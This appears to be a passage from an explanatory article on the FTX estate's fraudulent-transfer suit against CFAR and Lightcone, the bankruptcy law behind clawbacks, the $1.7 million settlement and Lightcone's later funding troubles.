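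Habryka has also blamed Moskovitz's concern for his reputation. In the podcast episode *oliver habryka on openphil and goodventures*, he argued that this concern grew around mid-2023 or early 2024 and restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. One of the hosts described the episode as "pretty one sided". The dates are too vague to show whether the concern led to the exit grant, but both are after the offices closed. By late 2024, Good Ventures would no longer accept any recommendation from Open Philanthropy to fund Lightcone.

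## The FTX estate's claim and the settlement

In October 2023, four months after Habryka warned donors about a clawback, the FTX estate sought CFAR's records to find out whether CFAR had received more than $4 million of the estate's funds, as Keely reported in *FTX Seeks Records From Effective Altruism-Tied Org In Ch. 11* (2023). In the same week the estate also sought a subpoena against the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, over at least $6.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The estate sued CFAR in May 2024, and the case ended in the second half of that year with a payment of $1.7 million.

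### Why an estate can reclaim money a charity has spent

A company that expects to fail could give away its property and leave its creditors with nothing. Creditors have long been able to sue the recipients. Bankruptcy law gives the same power to the trustee who acts for all the creditors, as the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Opinion* in an unrelated case explains. Section 548 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code covers transfers made in the two years before the filing. For FTX, that period began in November 2020, and FTX made all its payments to Lightcone in 2022.

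Under section 548, a trustee can cancel a transfer for actual or constructive fraud. Actual fraud means that the payer intended to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. To prove constructive fraud, the trustee has to show that the payer received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was in serious financial trouble, usually because it was already insolvent or the transfer made it so. Nobody's intentions matter for this second test. A donor gets nothing of equivalent value for a gift, so any large gift from an insolvent company is at risk.

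A recipient can be liable without having done anything wrong. Someone who took the money in good faith can keep it to the extent that they gave the payer something of value in exchange, but this rarely helps a charity. Spending the money is not a defence either, because section 550 allows the trustee to recover the value of the property instead of the property itself. A charity that has spent a grant on rent can still owe the full sum, while a landlord who provided the office space in good faith generally doesn't have to return the rent.

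Congress softened these rules in the Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998. A trustee cannot use constructive fraud to recover a charitable donation if it was at most 15% of the donor's gross income for the year, or if it was larger but consistent with the donor's usual giving. The exemption covers only gifts from a "natural person", which excludes companies and foundations. Habryka thought extending it to them would have been a substantial improvement.

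A commenter who knew the statute replied that this would not have helped Lightcone much, because the Act does not protect against claims of actual fraud. The commenter also doubted that Congress could write a fair rule for corporate gifts. A limit based on profits would have protected none of FTX's gifts, since FTX reported large losses on its tax returns. A much shorter look-back period would encourage owners who expected bankruptcy to rush money to their favourite causes. The commenter seems right about FTX, whose founder was giving away customers' money. Habryka's proposal would do more for charities whose corporate donors went bankrupt without committing fraud.

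### The complaint

The estate filed its suit in the Delaware bankruptcy court on 13 May 2024, as case 24-50066. PacerMonitor's docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists five bankrupt companies as plaintiffs, including FTX Trading, Alameda Research and North Dimension. The defendants were CFAR, two Lightcone companies and the FTX Foundation, which was not in bankruptcy.

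CFAR was the important defendant, because Lightcone's grants had legally gone to it. One of the two companies, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., was an almost empty shell. Habryka had set it up for future projects, and said it had never done more than receive $50 from him. The other, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, owned the hotel. CFAR was its sole owner, according to corrections by Habryka that Quillette (2024) reported. A judgment could therefore have threatened the hotel, but Tallinn's loan had priority, and the hotel was worth about as much as Lightcone owed him.

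The FTX estate sought about $4.9 million. Protos described a $2 million grant in March 2022 and 14 later transfers totalling $2.9 million. Those 14 almost certainly include the hotel deposit and a $1.5 million grant, which Protos mentioned as if they were additional. The estate listed two payments for the deposit and ten for the $1.5 million grant, which leaves two transfers, worth about $400,000 in total, and two unexplained dates.

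| Date in 2022 | Payment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Grant | $2.0 million |
| 8 July and 20 September | Two smaller transfers | about $0.4 million |
| 13 July and 18 August | Deposit for the hotel | $1.0 million |
| 3 October | Grant, in ten transfers | $1.5 million |
| Total | | $4.9 million |

This nearly matches Habryka's figures of $4 million in grants plus the deposit. The difference of about $100,000 seems to come from the smaller transfers, which he lists as a single $500,000 grant in August. In 2024 he accepted the estate's timeline as roughly accurate, so the "November" he lists for the last grant is probably a mistake or the month someone recorded the money.

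The estate alleged that a material portion of the October grant had gone to Lightcone and to buying and renovating the hotel. It made this allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but have not yet had the chance to prove. Habryka said Lightcone had spent the FTX grants mostly on the offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research. The legal claim depended on FTX's finances and intentions, so how the money was spent mattered little to it.

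CFAR's main known defence was that the donations had come from FTX's charitable arm, which was not bankrupt. It made this argument in November 2023 when it asked the court to throw out the estate's subpoena, as Lever reported in *Effective Altruism Org Seeks To Quash FTX Subpoena* (2023). The argument was serious because a trustee can only recover property in which the bankrupt companies had an interest. It was weaker for the deposit, which came from an account of North Dimension, one of the bankrupt companies.

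Lever (2024) reports in *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit* that a Berkeley non-profit, evidently CFAR, asked the court in July 2024 to dismiss the whole suit.

A ruling in another case suggests that the argument would probably not have ended the suit early. Goodly Labs, a non-profit working on AI, had received $685,000 from the FTX Foundation in two payments in 2022, and also argued that the money had come from a body outside the bankruptcy. In February 2026, Judge Karen Owens of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware allowed the fraudulent-transfer claims to go ahead (*Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*). FTX's creditors alleged that the money had left the bankrupt companies and passed through the foundation to Goodly on the same day, and that the same few insiders controlled both the companies and the foundation. She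 reasoned that if this was true, the court could treat the two steps as one transfer of the companies' property.

She also accepted that the creditors had made an adequate case for actual fraud. Donations improved the insiders' reputations, which helped hide the fraud and attract the investment Bankman-Fried needed to cover the missing money. That reasoning could apply to almost any gift the foundation made, including its grants to Lightcone. She dismissed a separate claim for unjust enrichment because nobody had alleged that Goodly knew of the fraud or had done anything wrong.

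At that stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true, so Goodly could still win. But more than fifteen months after the suit began, Goodly had learned only that most of the case would continue. CFAR and Lightcone could have expected a similar wait and a large legal bill.

### Why Lightcone had not returned the money

When the suit became public, commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Habryka why he had not given the money back. One pointed out that he had often written about the harm the movement might have done through its ties to FTX. According to Protos, the estate had complained that CFAR ignored its messages for months in 2023 and responded only after the estate went to court in October.

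Habryka admitted that he had ignored some of the messages. Everyone he spoke to had told him to find a lawyer first, and he spent several months interviewing candidates because so much was at stake. As he remembered it, they all advised him to wait, because they thought that the estate might not be able to settle yet and that it would use anything he said against him. He later thought this advice was "kind of a mistake". He also called "my lawyer told me so" a bad excuse for immoral behaviour in general, though he did not feel very guilty about his own decision.

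The FTX grants were already spent or committed, so during 2023 Habryka asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for funds to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF did not say whether its grant that year was meant for that purpose. Lightcone still offered the estate about $700,000, which Habryka described as a large fraction of Lightcone's assets and cash. He said the estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer.

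A commenter calculated that this was about 17.5 cents per dollar of grants, and asked whether accepting it would also have released CFAR and the hotel company. If so, Lightcone's lack of money would not be enough to justify such a low figure, because the estate would also have given up its claims against defendants who might have been able to pay more. Habryka would not answer because he feared losing attorney-client privilege. The commenter also thought that charities should return at least something in a case like this, since they had got some use out of the money and FTX's victims had got none.

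Other grantees agreed to return money. Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar projects, paid the estate $26.8 million, equal to all the FTX money they had received in 2022. The American charity accounted for $22.5 million of this. In return, the estate dropped its claims to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. A commenter in a discussion that Habryka started thought the charity had probably concluded that it had no workable defence for keeping the 2022 money. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers, announced that it had also gone through settlement proceedings to return FTX funds.

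The Effective Ventures settlement shows that some grantees could repay in full, but it doesn't show that Lightcone could have afforded to. Effective Ventures told donors that it had already secured the money and would not take it from its projects' budgets. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. If he was right, Open Philanthropy gave Effective Ventures the kind of help it refused to give Lightcone.

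Habryka's explanation is more convincing about Lightcone's lack of money than about its failure to reply. Lightcone was in debt for much of 2023 and had no obvious way to find $4 million. But a short reply through a lawyer would have cost little, and months without one are unlikely to have made the estate more receptive to a low offer.

### The $1.7 million settlement

The settlement came between the July 2024 request for dismissal and late November, when Habryka published his fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. He wrote in the appeal that Lightcone had given back "around half" of its FTX funding, and put the amount at $1.7 million, which is about 42% of the $4 million in grants. Legal fees took another 15%, or roughly $600,000, bringing the total cost of the claim to about $2.3 million.

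Lightcone did not have the $1.7 million, so Tallinn and SFC, SFF's parent organisation, supplied it, partly as an advance on later donations. Tallinn will withhold half of any future gift he would otherwise make to Lightcone through SFF and similar programmes, until he has withheld $1.29 million. That will take $2.58 million in recommendations. At $1 million a year, the amount SFF recommended in 2022, the deductions would last more than two and a half years.

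The remaining $410,000 was in effect a gift. Habryka attributed the difference to complicated negotiations, after which Tallinn thought it was fairer to recover the lower amount. Lightcone's eventual share of the cost is therefore about $1.9 million in reduced donations and legal fees.

Through the settlement, Tallinn and SFC in effect paid for $1.7 million of the Lightcone work that FTX had funded in 2022. Counting that sum as theirs reduces FTX's share of the year's $9.5 million in grants from 42% to 24%, and raises the combined share from SFF, Tallinn and SFC from 11% to 28%.

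Habryka's figures for the settlement leave out the $1 million deposit. If the estate has since collected it from the title company, its total recovery is $2.7 million, or 55% of what it originally sought.

The final payment was $1 million more than the offer the estate had turned down, so the creditors probably gained from the refusal, even after their own legal costs. In 2023, Habryka had thought Lightcone might owe $1.5 million, which was close to the final amount. The estate accepted less than half the value of the grants, probably because it could have collected little more without years of litigation. In the Effective Ventures case, the estate's lawyers had told the court that suing many of the smaller organisations that received money through Effective Ventures would not be worth the expense.

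Habryka wrote that handling the suit had also used most of his energy over the previous year. The suit delayed his plan to move projects into the new Lightcone company, and made Lightcone a bad home for a research institute he planned to model on Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed.

### Funding after the settlement

In late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and needed roughly $3 million for the next twelve months. Two thirds of that was interest on the hotel loan. Lightcone had negotiated a delay in the payment due in November 2024, so two $1 million payments fell in the same year, in March and November. Habryka told a commenter that missing them would have meant "something close to bankruptcy". He estimated that laying off all the specialist programmers and a third of the core staff would cut spending by only about 20%.

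The hotel did more business in 2024 than he had expected, but it still lost money. It earned about $1.8 million and spent $1.6 million on upkeep, staff, improvements and taxes, plus $1 million on interest. The $800,000 loss matched his forecast because income and upkeep were each $800,000 higher than he had predicted. He expected income of $2.6 million in 2025, enough for the hotel to break even.

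Lightcone had lost two of its three main funders, the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, the latter because of Good Ventures' refusal. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures' money for organisations that did almost any rationality community building, even as a small part of their work. He believed most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding.

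The suit may have made Lightcone a more awkward organisation to support. In June 2024 the *Guardian* reported on the suit and on a conference that another organisation had held in the hotel, whose speakers included people accused of promoting eugenics and scientific racism. The article also stated that FTX money had helped to buy the hotel, which according to *Quillette* was one of several errors that took nearly two days to correct. However, Habryka does not link Good Ventures' decision to the article or the suit in his appeal, and Open Philanthropy had already given Lightcone's other projects an exit grant in 2023.

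That left SFF, where about half of the grant recommenders usually had to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone because of personal ties, which reduced the amount they could award it. Tallinn's deductions then halved what remained. Habryka estimated "extremely roughly" that Lightcone could count on a sixth of its former funding. His estimate treats the three funders as equal, but SFF provided only $1 million of the $9.5 million in 2022. Half of that is about 5% of the total, so the loss was worse than he suggested, although Lightcone was also spending much less by then.

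He asked the people who used LessWrong and the hotel for donations. One user, drethelin, made the first donation, of $150,000, and Lightcone named part of the hotel's gardens in return. Others reported giving between $10 and $25,000. So many donors wanted a bench with a plaque that Lightcone doubled the price to $2,000. One donor who gave $3,000 wrote that anything beyond the $3 million needed to avoid large cuts would probably do more good elsewhere.

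Habryka argued that it was healthier for users to support such projects than for large philanthropists to do so through "long chains of deference", with little direct knowledge of the work. Despite the appeal, Lightcone still depended on Tallinn, who was its lender and the main source of SFF's money. $2 million of the $3 million it needed was interest owed to his company.
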